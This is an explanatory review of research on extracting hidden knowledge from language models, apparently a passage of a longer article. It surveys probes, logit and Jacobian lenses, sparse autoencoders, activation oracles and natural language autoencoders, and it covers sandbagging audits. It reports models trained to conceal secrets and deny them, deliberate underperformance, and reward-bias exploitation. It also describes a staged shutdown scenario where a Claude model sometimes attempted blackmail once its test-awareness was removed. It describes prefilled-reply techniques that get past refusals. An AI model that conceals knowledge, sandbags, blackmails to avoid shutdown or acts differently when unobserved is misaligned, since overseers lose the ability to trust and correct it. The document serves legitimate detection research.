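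If a sound probe finds the right answers after unlearning, the unlearning has failed. The developer learns much less if the probe finds nothing, and still has to try retraining and other kinds of probe. Even then, the developer cannot be certain that the unlearning worked.

### Practical limits

The main restriction is that the probe can only choose among candidate answers. It can identify which of four dates a model recognises, but it cannot write a proof or a program, or work on problems whose possible answers nobody can list.

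The detector also needs the base model. A developer that has just applied unlearning or fine-tuning to a model will have the earlier version, but an outside tester often will not. If a model learned to sandbag during its original training, there may be no earlier version that is both honest and capable enough to use.

The models in these experiments are also far smaller than the leading ones. Dingeto did most of the work on Gemma 2 9B, which has about 9 billion parameters. Several of the trained models come from a single training run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary across runs. The free-form detector has been tried on only one model. A model trained against the readout can defeat it without losing its abilities.

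## Can a secret be found without a list of candidate answers, and does questioning do as well?

Researchers have found secrets without a list of candidate answers by converting a model's activations into words. But in the experiments that compared this with questioning, the best forms of questioning generally did as well or better. The main comparison is *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, in which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying they had it.

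### Three secret-keepers

The first model plays a version of the board game Taboo, giving hints about a word it never says. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 300 conversations in which an assistant hinted at a word such as "gold" and a user guessed wrong. The word never appeared in the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints. Another 150 examples trained it to refuse demands for the word.

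The second model follows an instruction hidden in the prompt in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. For example, a user asks when smartphones were first made, and the encoded instruction is to reply as a telegram. The model answers in capitals with "STOP" between the sentences. Cywiński and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 43,000 examples like this, plus 5,000 in which it refused to decode the instruction.

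The third model acts on the user's gender but denies knowing it. The researchers trained two versions of Gemma 2 9B, one for a female user and one for a male user, on 500 questions whose best answer depends on gender. For a question about how much iron to consume each day, the training answer was 18 mg for the female user and 8 mg for the male user. No example stated the user's gender outright, and further examples trained the model to say that it couldn't tell.

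The researchers checked that each model used its secret, because a model that denies a secret it never uses would be a poor test. They asked the Taboo model to think of any word and hint at it, gave the second model 20 new encoded instructions, and asked the third 400 two-option questions, such as which sex chromosomes the user has. Each model scored far higher than the original model it came from, and about as high as the original did when the prompt stated the secret.

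Training on a small, narrow dataset can also leave traces in the activations that make a secret too easy to read. In an earlier draft of the study, white-box tools did unrealistically well on the Taboo model for this reason. The researchers fixed the problem by mixing ten times as much ordinary chat into the training data.

### From a vector to words

A model normally converts only its final vector into a score for each token. The *logit lens* applies the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer:

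$$p = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream vector after layer $\ell$, "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a vector into token scores. The scores rank every token in the vocabulary, so the tester does not need to supply candidates.

In one example, the Taboo model for "gold" described its word as both a metal and a colour. At layer 32, the logit lens ranked "gold" first, and its top 100 tokens included words for gold in many other languages, along with "Sorry" and many other apologies. The readout mixes the secret with whatever else the model might be about to output, so someone still has to pick the secret out.

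A method similar to the logit lens compares the vector directly with the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model, then lists the tokens with the highest cosine similarity. This may work better for a concept that is active at the current position but is not a likely next word.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that splits a vector into parts. Its training rewards it for rebuilding the vector from a large set of fixed directions, called features, while using only a few at a time:

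$$h \approx b + \sum_f a_f v_f$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $v_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, and $a_f$ is how strongly the feature is active, which is zero for most features. Researchers label a feature by having a language model describe the texts that activate it, or by listing the tokens closest to its direction. Cywiński and colleagues used autoencoders that other people had trained on the original models, so nobody needed to know the secrets to build them.

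Many of the most active features are useless to a tester because they respond to things like punctuation. The researchers therefore scored each feature as

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{\rho_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is its average activation over the chosen tokens and $\rho_f$ is the share of all tokens in ordinary text that activate it. Suppose a punctuation feature has an average activation of 20 and is active on half of all tokens, while a feature for gold has an average of 5 and is active on one token in 10,000 (invented numbers). With natural logarithms, punctuation scores 20 × 0.69, or about 14, and gold scores 5 × 9.2, or 46.

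### How often an auditor guessed the secret

To test these tools, Cywiński and colleagues gave an *auditor*, a smaller language model, one prompt, the reply, and the output of one tool, and had it guess the secret. The auditor got one guess at the word or the gender and five at the hidden instruction. For the instruction, another model rated how close the best guess came, so those figures are similarity scores, not shares of correct guesses.

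Nobody supplied a list of words or instructions, but the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. The researchers also used this knowledge to choose where to read. For gender, they took vectors at words like "my" in the user's question. Gender has only two possible answers here, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

With ordinary prompts, such as a request for a hint or a question about posture at a desk, the results were as follows:

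| What the auditor saw | Secret word (%) | Hidden instruction (similarity, %) | User's gender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42 | 24 | 52 |
| + logit lens | 84 | 19 | 68 |
| + similar tokens | 85 | 49 | 56 |
| + feature descriptions | 62 | 20 | 85 |
| + feature tokens | 85 | 35 | 58 |

The tools detected something that the secret training had added to the model. When the researchers took the same readings from the original Gemma model, the auditor named the secret word at most 30% of the time, less often than with no tool.

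But a better guesser might not have needed the tools to find the Taboo model's word, since the model's hints are meant to give it away. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, trained 20 such models with different words. A 12-billion-parameter model that read only their hints named the word at least once in ten tries for 95% of them. The figure for the logit lens was 75%, even with five guesses per try. The auditor in the later study had only 4 billion parameters, so the tools may partly have made up for its weakness.

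No tool was best for all three secrets. Cywiński and colleagues conclude that lists of tokens are generally more useful than feature descriptions, but the descriptions did much better when the secret was gender. A tester who does not know the secret would have trouble deciding which tool to trust.

The harder test used prompts that demanded the secret, and the models mostly refused to answer. The auditor learns nothing from a refusal, so it has to use a tool or question the model in another way.

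The researchers tried several ways to get the model to reveal its secret. In one, they wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, they wrote a conversation in which the assistant declines to answer, and let the model continue the *user's* next message from an opening such as "Yes, my gender is:".

| What the auditor saw | Secret word (%) | Hidden instruction (similarity, %) | User's gender (%) |
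|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| + logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| + similar tokens | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| + feature descriptions | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| + feature tokens | 3 | 42 | 61 |
| + prepared opening, model's turn | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| + prepared opening, user's turn | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The 87% for gender is good evidence that an internal reading can pick the right one of two answers while the model refuses to give it. For the open-ended hidden instruction, the best tool raised the similarity score from 13% to 52%, so it recovered the secret only in part. The prepared openings beat every white-box tool on all three secrets, though only barely on the secret word. Adding noise to the activations, sampling more randomly, and filling the prompt with examples of an assistant giving away secrets hardly helped, and all left the auditor at 60% or less on gender.

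This is a worse result for internal readings than Dingeto's multiple-choice tests, where a probe roughly matched or beat cues in the model's output.

### Why prepared openings work, and when they might not

A model that has learned to refuse usually does so in its first few words. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) explains that supplying the opening of the reply skips those words, which prevents refusals that depend on how the reply begins. Having the model write the user's turn may work because the model learned to keep its secret only when writing as the assistant.

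When given a prepared opening, the Taboo model rarely refused, but it often gave a wrong word, such as "secret". Its training had apparently suppressed the English word. Asking for the word in another language did not work alone, but when Cywiński and colleagues combined this request with the opening, the model revealed the word far more often.

The white-box tools failed on the Taboo model for a different reason. That model can refuse to reveal its word without representing the word internally, and then its activations contain little to find. The model with the hidden instruction, by contrast, has the encoded text in its prompt and decodes it while reading. At the token that completes the code for "demonstrate", the vector closely resembled the one for that word. An internal reading therefore depends on the model using the secret when the reading is taken, so a tester may do better by giving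 the model a task that requires the secret than by asking about it.

The success of a prepared opening also depends on its wording. Of ten openings that the researchers tried for gender, the worst led to the right answer 45% of the time and the best 88%. For the hidden instruction, all ten scored at least 98%. The researchers could choose the best opening because they had practice cases with known answers, which a tester facing a real secret would not have. Choosing the layer for a white-box tool also depends on such cases.

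A tester also needs to be able to write part of the model's reply, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. Writing part of the reply still requires much less access than reading the activations.

Developers could train models to resist this kind of questioning. *INSEP* (2026), for example, describes a defence that trains a model to refuse after any of 86 different openings. If such training works, white-box tools could become more effective than questioning, but only if the model still represents its secret while refusing.

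Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that getting a secret out of a model that reveals it easily is little evidence of how good the method is. They trained a model to search code for security flaws and report only the kinds that a weaker overseer model would also find. The trained model names the other flaws in reasoning that the overseer cannot see, and leaves them out of its answer.

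Finke and colleagues' model resisted ten rounds of questioning by another model much better than earlier model organisms did. Since it works out the answer before withholding it, it would be a good test for white-box tools. But they tried to extract the answers with prompts, noise in the weights and further training, none of which reads activations. It is not yet known whether the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder would succeed where questioning fails.

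### Secrets that nobody planted for an experiment

All the models discussed so far kept secrets because researchers had trained them to, usually in one short round of fine-tuning. A secret that comes from a developer's own training may be spread more widely through the network and leave fewer traces that are easy to find. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore studied Chinese models whose developers train them to censor political topics. When asked about Falun Gong or the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, these models often refuse to answer or state falsehoods, but they sometimes answer correctly.

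The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 90 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. To get the right answers, they had GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these topics, answer each question 20 times. They split its answers into separate facts, kept those that appeared at least three times, and had another model check them, which left more than 1,500. For a question about symbols of the Tiananmen protests, the facts included candles and the Goddess of Democracy statue.

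This table gives the average share of those facts in a single reply:

| Method | Qwen3-32B (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 14 |
| Instruction to be truthful | 57 | 17 |
| Prepared opening, model's turn | 52 | 22 |
| Prepared opening, user's turn | 47 | 9 |
| Plain-text transcript | 54 | 29 |
| 16 worked examples | 72 | 34 |
| Refusal direction removed | 61 | 25 |
| Steering toward truthfulness | 62 | 23 |
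| Fine-tuning for honesty | 55 | 52 |
| *GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison* | *82* | *82* |

For the plain-text transcript, the researchers removed the chat formatting and had the model continue a document. In it, a censored "Chinese AI" dodges the question, followed by a note that a more objective AI would answer differently, and the text ends with "Unbiased AI:". This reduced the share of Qwen3-32B's replies that contradicted at least one fact from 37% to 17%, the lowest of any method that made the model more truthful.

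The worked examples were truthful answers the model had given earlier to unrelated questions. Filling the prompt with random chat also made the model noticeably more truthful, so the examples may not have worked by encouraging honesty. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the censorship training may wear off in longer conversations. Across ten replies per question, fine-tuning for honesty raised the share of facts recovered from Qwen3-VL-8B from 26% to 73%. Like the worked examples, the fine-tuning data included nothing on the censored topics, so the extra facts must have come from what the model already knew.

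Stopping a model from refusing does not make it honest. After the researchers removed the direction associated with refusals from Qwen3-VL-8B, the model almost never refused, but the share of its replies containing a falsehood rose from 45% to 58%.

Having the model write the user's turn had worked best on models built to keep secrets, but here it made both models less truthful overall. Qwen3-32B tended to finish the user's message and then write a reply that was still censored, and the smaller model usually stopped after a few words. This is a good reason not to rank methods only by their success on model organisms.

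The best black-box methods also worked on much larger models. Scored from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, DeepSeek-R1's replies averaged 15 without help, 77 with worked examples and 83 with the transcript. Qwen3.5-397B's replies averaged 27, 51 and 76 in the same three conditions.

The white-box methods did less well. Steering helped, but it recovered fewer facts than worked examples did in both models. Sparse autoencoders were of little use. The researchers trained one on general text and looked at which features became active when a model began to answer. A question about Falun Gong's campaigns abroad did activate a feature for handing out leaflets, which its members often do, but most features only reflected words already in the text. A secret word or a gender can show up as a single feature, whereas an account of what happened to a dissident's family probably cannot. (Later methods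 train a model to describe activations in whole sentences.)

Censored models are more realistic than model organisms, but what they know is harder to establish. No password brings out everything a censored model knows, so a fact it never mentions may be one it is hiding or one it never learned. Qwen3-32B gave several different names for the wife of Liu Xiaobo, a dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, in sample replies about his relatives, even with methods that got it to discuss her house arrest. That looks more like ignorance than censorship. The censorship was also incomplete, since Qwen3-32B gave 69% of the facts in ten ordinary replies.

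### A probe against the model's own judgement

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether a probe could tell the models' false replies from their truthful ones. They compared the probe with asking each model whether its own reply, presented as another model's, was accurate. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false replies labelled false and the share of truthful replies labelled truthful, so guessing gives 50%.

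| Judge | Qwen3-32B (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model, told that another model wrote the reply | 86 | 83 |
| The model, asked about its own last reply | 75 | 34 |
| Probe | 71 | 83 |
| *GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison* | *92* | *96* |

The models could identify their own falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model could, as long as the prompt did not present the falsehoods as their own. When the researchers asked about "your last response", the smaller model called the response false after about half of its truthful replies and only a fifth of its false ones.

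The probe carried over to censorship even though its training data had nothing to do with China. In each of the 306 training pairs, the model made the same statement twice, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. Because the statement did not change, the probe could only learn to detect the effect of the instruction.

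However, the probe's threshold did not carry over to the censored topics. The researchers had set it to flag only 1% of ordinary chat replies as false, but it flagged 43% of Qwen3-32B's truthful replies on those topics. The 83% for the smaller model may also be unreliable, because the probe's AUC was only about 0.55 for both models on the ten questions set aside for development.

A probe takes less compute than questioning, because the model does not have to write out a judgement. It could also be more useful on a model that lies about its own replies as consistently as it lies about the facts, which these models did not do. But with either method, a tester learns only that a reply is false. To find out what the model left out, they still have to get the model to say it or use a tool that turns activations into words.

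## Can activations be translated into sentences, and can the translation be trusted?

Researchers can train a language model to translate another model's activations into sentences. These translations have recovered secrets and revealed signs that a model recognised a test without saying so. But they also contain many false details, so a tester has to check them by another method.

### Asking questions about activations

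A researcher can give a language model a vector taken from another model and ask a question about it. Pan and colleagues named this task LatentQA in 2024, but they and others trained models for narrow versions of it. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues used more varied training and tested the resulting models, also called activation oracles, on tasks that were not part of the training.

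An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. To ask about three activations from layer 18, the researcher writes a prompt with the layer number, three placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, each activation $v$ goes into the vector $h$ at its placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling gives every activation the same length as the vector it joins, whatever layer or model it comes from.

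Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the target model had an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about the assistant's behaviour. In others, the oracle answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, it received activations from part of a text and predicted up to 20 tokens just before or after that part. This last task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

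All the training activations came from the original models. The researchers then used the oracles on fine-tuned versions, including the three secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues had built. With prompts that demanded the secret, an oracle found the Taboo model's word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool, and scored 59% on the hidden instruction, compared with 52%. It also matched or beat the best form of questioning on two of the three secrets, but not on the hidden instruction, where a prepared opening had scored 97%.

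Oracles answer even when they have little evidence. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guessed wrong, and the oracles were not trained to express doubt.

### From activation to text and back

An oracle can only answer the questions a tester thinks to ask, and training one mostly requires questions with known answers. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that avoids both problems, the *natural language autoencoder* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). It starts as two copies of the target model. The *verbaliser* receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation.

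Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one $\hat h$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write the kind of description that lets the reconstructor come close. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

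where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the autoencoder's error is 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This goal does not require readable English. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and they penalised the verbaliser during later training to keep its descriptions readable. They also checked whether the two copies were using a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relied on the words' ordinary meanings.

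The descriptions still get many details wrong. For a couplet about a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims which recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable, so they gave both kinds more weight. They could only measure this for claims about the text, and an odd claim about what the model represents is harder to judge. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call a description false even if it mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, since the mention might conceivably reflect the underlying computation.

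Each description runs to hundreds of tokens, which makes it impractical to describe every token of a long transcript.

### Words a model is disposed to say

Another tool from Anthropic, the *Jacobian lens*, produces single words instead of sentences. It applies a fixed calculation to the activation, so it is less likely than a second language model to add information that the activation doesn't contain.

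The logit lens treats a vector from an earlier layer as if it came from the last one, which works poorly if the model represents the same word differently in different layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this. They calculate how a tiny change to each number in the earlier vector would change each number in the final vectors, at the same token and at later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

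$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The second formula is the logit lens with $J_\ell$ added. On a single prompt, the effects depend on what the model happens to be doing, but averaging across many contexts picks out the words that an activation tends to make the model say at some point.

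Suppose vectors had two numbers, and in the final layer the first stood for "spider" and the second for "ant". Suppose also that the later layers swap the two numbers. A model that has worked out "spider" by layer 10 would then have the vector (0, 3) there, which the logit lens reads as "ant". The Jacobian would be

$$J_{10} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns (0, 3) into (3, 0), so the Jacobian lens reads "spider".

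Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a real case like this. Claude had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" partway through the layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to match.

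Gurnee and colleagues tested how much depends on these patterns by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's vector into a part that a few of the lens's word directions could account for and a remainder. The first part made up only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five outputs 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

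The lens can miss knowledge that a model uses in other ways. After Claude read a passage in Spanish, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in its activations made it name the wrong language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in one token. Many models split numbers into single digits, so their lenses would have no direction for "1948".

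### A replication on an open model

Anthropic invited outside researchers to assess this work and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The most relevant response is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory, and that the lens gives an approximate view of it. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important things and produce many false positives.

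Nanda and two colleagues tried the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They averaged over only 25 short prompts, because the original paper's tests had shown that ten worked almost as well as 1,000. Swapping a concept had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. Their tests of typos and of concepts shared between languages also succeeded, but those of poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks the failures may be due to experimental error or a weaker model.

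On two-step questions in Qwen, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate one. This could be because the patterns for "France" and "Paris" overlap, so that replacing "France" changes the answer only by partly replacing "Paris", without the model using "France" as a step. In Claude, swapping the intermediate answer worked better in the relevant layers, which is evidence against this explanation. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too simple to distinguish the two possibilities.

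Beyond the original results, the replication found that the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" when a sentence was ambiguous. Steering against these tokens seemed to make Qwen worse at resolving the ambiguity. In one hand-picked example, the model no longer identified the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat."

The other commentaries are mostly about consciousness, and the lens does not depend on how that debate turns out. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory inspired the work, call it a landmark but list several differences between the model and the brain.

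### Recognising a test without saying so

Anthropic has used both of its tools to look for signs that Claude recognises a safety test. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts and flagged the transcript if the autoencoder's description at any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. They found signs that Claude was aware of being tested in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions while coding, though Claude never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% on ordinary conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

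Nobody knows how the model really interpreted the situation, so the researchers checked whether the share of transcripts flagged changed as expected. Steering the model toward a representation of being tested raised the share, and steering away lowered it. When they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, the share fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations. The absolute numbers mean little, since checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would flag more transcripts. In one test, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own explicit statements did, apparently because the randomly chosen tokens missed the relevant passages.

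Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that these checks track some difference between tests and real use. They point out that a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would respond in the same way as a belief that the situation is a test, so the checks cannot distinguish the two.

Gurnee and colleagues went further and removed the representation, using a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. In 180 ordinary runs, the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and related words, the model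 mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs it still refused, on ethical grounds.

Nanda is cautious about this result because removing those directions may simply stop the model from writing words like "test", which could change its later reasoning. But Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unedited model did not attempt blackmail even in runs where it never mentioned a test. The percentages imply about 52 such runs, and at the edited model's rate, about four of them would have included an attempt.

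### The model's knowledge or the translator's?

A tester could give an oracle the activations of the earlier model, which gives 1949 as the World Health Organization's founding year, and ask when the organization was founded. If the oracle answers 1948, it may have read the year from the activations. But it may instead have used them to work out the question and then answered from its own memory, since it began as a copy of a model that had learned the year. If it answered from memory, the tester has learned nothing about whether the model under test still has the answer.

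Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether a model needs activations to answer questions about facts such as a country's currency. They compared a model trained on LatentQA, which received activations, with a copy that lacked this training and received only the text. For Llama 3.1 8B, both averaged 64%. For Ministral 8B, the model with activations scored 61% and the one with text scored 68%. Earlier researchers had used the same questions to show that their methods worked, but a model could answer them just as well without activations.

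Li and colleagues also trained a model to rebuild the original text from Llama's activations, and gave its imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy again averaged 64%, although it did worse than the LatentQA model on questions about athletes. A translator can therefore do well by recovering the question from the activations and answering it from memory. In a further experiment, the translator had knowledge that the target model lacked, and it often used that knowledge to make up answers.

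A fair test needs facts that only the target model has learned. For such a test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts about fictional people and then gave it only a person's name. Models trained on LatentQA did barely better than chance. Karvonen and colleagues later built their own version with 100 people, each with attributes such as a favourite food and sport. Their oracles, which had never seen these facts, answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly for the open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Without oracle training, the open-weight figure was about 5%.

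Li and colleagues' objection cannot explain this improvement, because the answers were in neither the prompt nor the oracle's memory. But the fine-tuned models could answer over 80% of such questions when asked directly, so the oracles failed to recover most of what the models had learned. Some of those facts may never have been in the activations, since the models had processed only a name.

Another way around the problem is to describe the difference between two models' activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this with Taboo models and the original models they were fine-tuned from. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. If both models read the same text, subtraction removes much of what the text contributes, and what remains comes largely from the fine-tuning.

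One of Anthropic's successes is harder to interpret. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the model that scores answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. They taught it about these biases with documents describing an invented study. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor identified this hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts with an autoencoder, against under 3% with other tools. But the autoencoder started as a copy of the trained model, so it had already learned about the invented study. The autoencoder still helps an auditor find out what the model has learned, but its output is weaker evidence that the model was using that information when it wrote a particular recipe.

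### Oracles that learn to leave something out

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that training an oracle on the model under suspicion made it work worse, though a tester might expect the opposite. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hint at one of five secret words, and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different word and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same word.

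Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but failed to report it. It had plausibly learned to ignore the word because the word was present in all the training activations but was not the answer to the training questions. The effect was much smaller for models trained to refuse requests for the word, and all the oracles were less able to read those models.

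An oracle's failure to find hidden knowledge is therefore weak evidence that there is none. If a tester suspects that a model is hiding something, an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model, if one exists, may be the better choice. Before relying on a negative result, the tester can plant a known secret in another copy of the model and check that the oracle finds it.

### When a description counts as evidence

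A description can be false even when it produces a good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can also identify an activation without explaining what it does. For example, "Korean court history, in the middle of a book title" may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild an activation, but it does not explain how the model uses it. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, found that descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

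A description is much stronger evidence when it leads to a prediction that someone can check without the translator. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the reply, even before the user's message mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

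Researchers can also check a description by editing it and testing whether the edit changes the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a formula in the prompt rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The descriptions mentioned the reward, although the model never did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when it was steered with a random vector. The edit contained nothing that directly favoured odd numbers, so the model was probably using information about the reward. Šekrst and Geld object that the result does not show whether this information is a belief or just a representation of the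 prompt. That distinction matters less when the aim is to find knowledge the model withholds.

A tester could check a hidden answer in the same way. If a model answers 1949 because it is avoiding 1948, replacing its representation of the right answer with 1949 should make it avoid 1949 instead. If the oracle had supplied 1948 from its own memory, the model would have no such representation to replace, and the edit should have no systematic effect.

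A failed intervention is less informative than a successful one, because a description can be right even when an edit at the chosen layer changes nothing. When Opus 4.6 wrote the couplet about a carrot, the descriptions suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Replacing its activation with one rebuilt from a description about a mouse did not change the rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

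## Can internal readings expose a model that underperforms on purpose?

Internal readings can sometimes expose a model that underperforms on purpose, or "sandbags", but so far they have been too unreliable for testers to act on without other evidence. In a blinded trial in 2025, a probe correctly flagged one of two sandbagging models, but the auditors cleared that model.

Detecting that a model is sandbagging differs from recovering the answer it withholds. Dingeto's divergence detector does some of both, but it needs candidate answers, which tests of programming or computer security usually don't have. In those tests, the tester mainly wants to know whether a low score reflects the model's real ability. The tester may also try to remove the sandbagging, for instance by training the model, which can work without revealing whether the model was sandbagging.

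### A flag instead of an answer

A *deception probe* scores how deceptive a model's activations look, but gives no information about the right answer. Cooney rebuilt and tested a widely used design from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The design uses Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, each preceded by an instruction telling the model to be honest or deceptive. It cuts the last five words from each statement and trains a linear classifier on activations from the last five remaining tokens. A statement's truth is seldom clear without its ending, so the probe has to pick up the effect of the instruction.

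The researchers average the probe's scores over a reply's tokens and flag the reply if the average exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that only 1% of ordinary chat replies exceed it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at that setting. However, Cooney found that their published code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

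The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 when a prompt told ordinary models to lie, but only 0.52, barely better than guessing, on Cooney's 13 model organisms. These include models that deliberately get maths questions wrong in English and then deny it. The AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy came from the probe's threshold.

A model can also sandbag without lying, since playing a bad move or mistyping a command doesn't state anything false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) challenges the assumption behind many of these probes that deceiving is the same as lying.

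### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the blinded trial. A red team built five models, and a blue team of three or four auditors had to identify which were sandbagging, and on which tasks. The tasks were reasoning puzzles, programming, graduate-level science questions, tic-tac-toe, and a security exercise in which a model searches a computer system for a hidden string.

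Two of the models were password-locked to imitate a weaker model. The other three were benign, though the red team could give them odd habits as long as their accuracy stayed within five percentage points of the original model's. To win, the auditors had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each password-locked model and at most 50% to each benign one. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

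The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations. They then had another 80 in which they could also train the models. They got no feedback on their performance between the two stages.

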